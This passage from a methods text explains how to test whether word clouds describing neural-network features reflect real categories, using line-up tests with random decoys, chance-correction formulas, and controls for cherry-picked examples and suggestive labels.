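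An engineer could start an annotation session with ten random clouds, then tell the annotators where the words came from. Annotators who named categories for some of these clouds will probably want more evidence before they name another. The engineer should still mix more random clouds into the main session, because the training may change how often people say "yes".

In the other procedure, the line-up, the administrator hides the real chart among charts of random data, and an observer who has never seen the data picks the one that looks different. With 19 decoys, an observer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real chart, which matches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Neither the observer nor the person showing the charts should know which one is real. Failure to pick the real chart is not evidence that the data contain no pattern.

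Wickham and colleagues applied the line-up to a tag cloud used to explore word frequencies in Darwin's *Origin of Species*. For feature 17, the engineer would instead ask an observer which set of words belongs together best, with the real cloud hidden among 19 matched random ones. She could not be the observer herself, because she has already seen the real cloud.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes earlier work in which line-ups detected the effect of one variable about as well as a standard t-test, under relatively simple conditions. It supports using line-ups when no numerical test exists, which is roughly the case for word clouds because no formula can reliably predict whether people will recognise a category.

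If K observers look at a line-up of 20 and k of them pick the real chart, the probability of so many correct picks by chance is

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with K trials and probability 1/20

(Wickham and colleagues print ≤ here, apparently by mistake.) For example, three or more of ten observers would pick the real cloud by chance only 1.2% of the time. This assumes that the observers guess independently, but one odd word in the real cloud could attract them all, as in word intrusion. The result also depends on which decoys they see, because, as *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out, a viewer can compare the real chart with only a finite number of random ones. Showing each observer new decoys helps with this, but it doesn't stop an odd word in the real cloud from attracting them all.

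To test a whole network, the engineer could show each of its thirty features in a line-up with four decoys instead of 19, which would take much less reading. Someone guessing would get six right on average, and twelve or more only about 1% of the time.

The real cloud also has to stand out because of its words, not its font sizes. For a similar reason, *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) objects to charts that show the real data in a different colour from the random data. Repeated words cause a subtler problem. A cloud containing "love my", "loves his" and "loved it" looks unusual at a glance because the phrases share a stem. The repetition is real structure, but an observer can notice it without recognising that the phrases express affection. The line-up shows only that the words differ from random ones, so the engineer still has to ask what they have in common.

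### Correcting the share of meaningful clouds

Suppose annotators call a share m of the model's clouds meaningful, and a share r of the random clouds. A simple correction is

s = (m − r) / (1 − r)

To see where it comes from, let s be the share of the model's clouds that have a real category. Annotators say "yes" to all of these, and to a share r of the rest:

m = s + (1 − s) × r

Solving for s gives the correction. It has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, with r in place of the agreement expected by chance.

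Annotators called 87.1% of the BERT clusters meaningful. If they would also have called 40% of random clouds meaningful (an invented figure), the corrected share is 0.471 / 0.6, or about 79%. The table shows other possibilities.

| Invented rate for random clouds | Corrected share of the 87.1% result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 36% |

A moderate r changes the result little because most clouds passed. The correction is large only when r is close to m. With r at 40%, about one in ten of the clouds that annotators called meaningful would have passed by chance, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

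The estimate also has a margin of error. If the 40% came from 50 random clouds, the corrected share would have a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 87%, even if all the assumptions held.

The simple formula assumes that annotators recognise every real category. If they recognise only a share h, the denominator becomes h − r. With h at 90%, the corrected share rises from 79% to 94%, so the simple formula can give too low a figure. The formula also assumes that a model's meaningless clouds look like random ones. This may be false for clusters of neighbouring vectors, which tend to contain loosely related words. If annotators said "yes" to 60% of these meaningless clusters but to only 40% of random clouds, the true share would be 68%, and the formula's figure would be too high.

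The rates at which people find categories in real and random word clouds have to come from the same question and the same rule for combining answers. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the random rate more than tripled when one annotator's "yes" was enough to count as finding a category. A team that settles disagreements by discussion, as the BERT team did, would have to do the same for the random clouds.

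Even a correct calculation depends on what counts as random. For the neurons in that study, m was 80%. The corrected share is 77% with random sentences as the baseline, but slightly below zero with random directions. The top sentences of a neuron therefore had much more in common than random sentences did, but no more than the top sentences of an arbitrary direction. Only the comparison with random directions tests whether the individual neurons are special, and someone who had compared them only with random sentences might easily have reported a success.

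### Showing the best clouds and suggesting the answer

Researchers usually print a few clouds with obvious categories. In the calculation with 200 categories, a random cloud of 20 words had a 0.8% chance of containing five or more words from one category. On average, 1,000 random clouds would include about eight of these, enough to fill a page with convincing examples.

To avoid this, researchers can choose which clouds to print before looking at them, or print a random sample. Heap and colleagues printed a random sample of features in an appendix, for the trained network and each random version. Researchers can still pick the clearest examples to explain what a method does, as long as they tell the reader how many they looked through.

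Selection also does less harm if the evidence comes from a later experiment. Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes picking ten vectors whose top tokens, such as "safe" and "peace", looked coherent and harmless. They then increased the weights of those vectors in GPT2, and the toxicity of its text fell by almost half. That result does not depend on how typical the ten lists were.

A reader's agreement with a suggested label, such as "affection" above a cloud, is not an independent test, because the person who wrote the label had already searched the 200 categories. Seeing the label may also affect how the reader judges the words. Sweklej and Balas (2024), in *Semantic versus perceptual priming*, showed people four words and asked which one did not belong. People who had first seen the word that linked the other three were more accurate and more confident. The hints were correct,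 so the experiment doesn't show what a wrong hint would do. But if a wrong hint also raises confidence, annotators' confidence would be a poor guide to whether the label is right.

The simplest remedy is to name the category from one set of words and test it on another. The engineer could show annotators the 20 highest-scoring phrases for feature 17, write down "affection", and then mix the phrases ranked 21 to 40 with 20 random phrases. Other people, who have not seen the first 20 phrases, would mark every phrase that expresses affection. If 2% of the phrases in the reviews express affection, a random set of 20 would contain three or more of them only 0.7% of the time. This figure applies because the category was named before the test.

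The figure is 32% for a vague label that fits 10% of phrases, so the test needs the random phrases. Using phrases from another collection of reviews makes the test harder, and neuron 221 would have failed it.

### Real categories that nobody can name

All these controls measure which categories people recognise, but a model may use others. For this reason, Geva and colleagues think their results underestimate how many concepts the vectors contain. Some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", require knowledge that annotators may lack, and others require a background in linguistics. Even though the students could look words up, each list took 8.5 minutes on average.

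A cloud of surnames in a restaurant classifier, for example, might list award-winning chefs, a category that annotators who don't follow cooking would miss. But someone could explain any failure to find a category this way, even for a random cloud, so the claim that annotators missed a category needs its own evidence.

If the engineer suspects that the names belong to chefs, she can ask someone who knows the restaurant trade, or test whether other chefs' names raise the feature's value more than other surnames do. If she has no idea what the words share, she can still test whether the classifier treats them alike. She can replace one of the names in new reviews with another from the cloud and record how much the prediction changes, then repeat the test using random, equally common surnames as the replacements. If names from the cloud change the prediction much less than the random surnames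 do, the classifier treats them as a group, even though annotators could not say what the names have in common.
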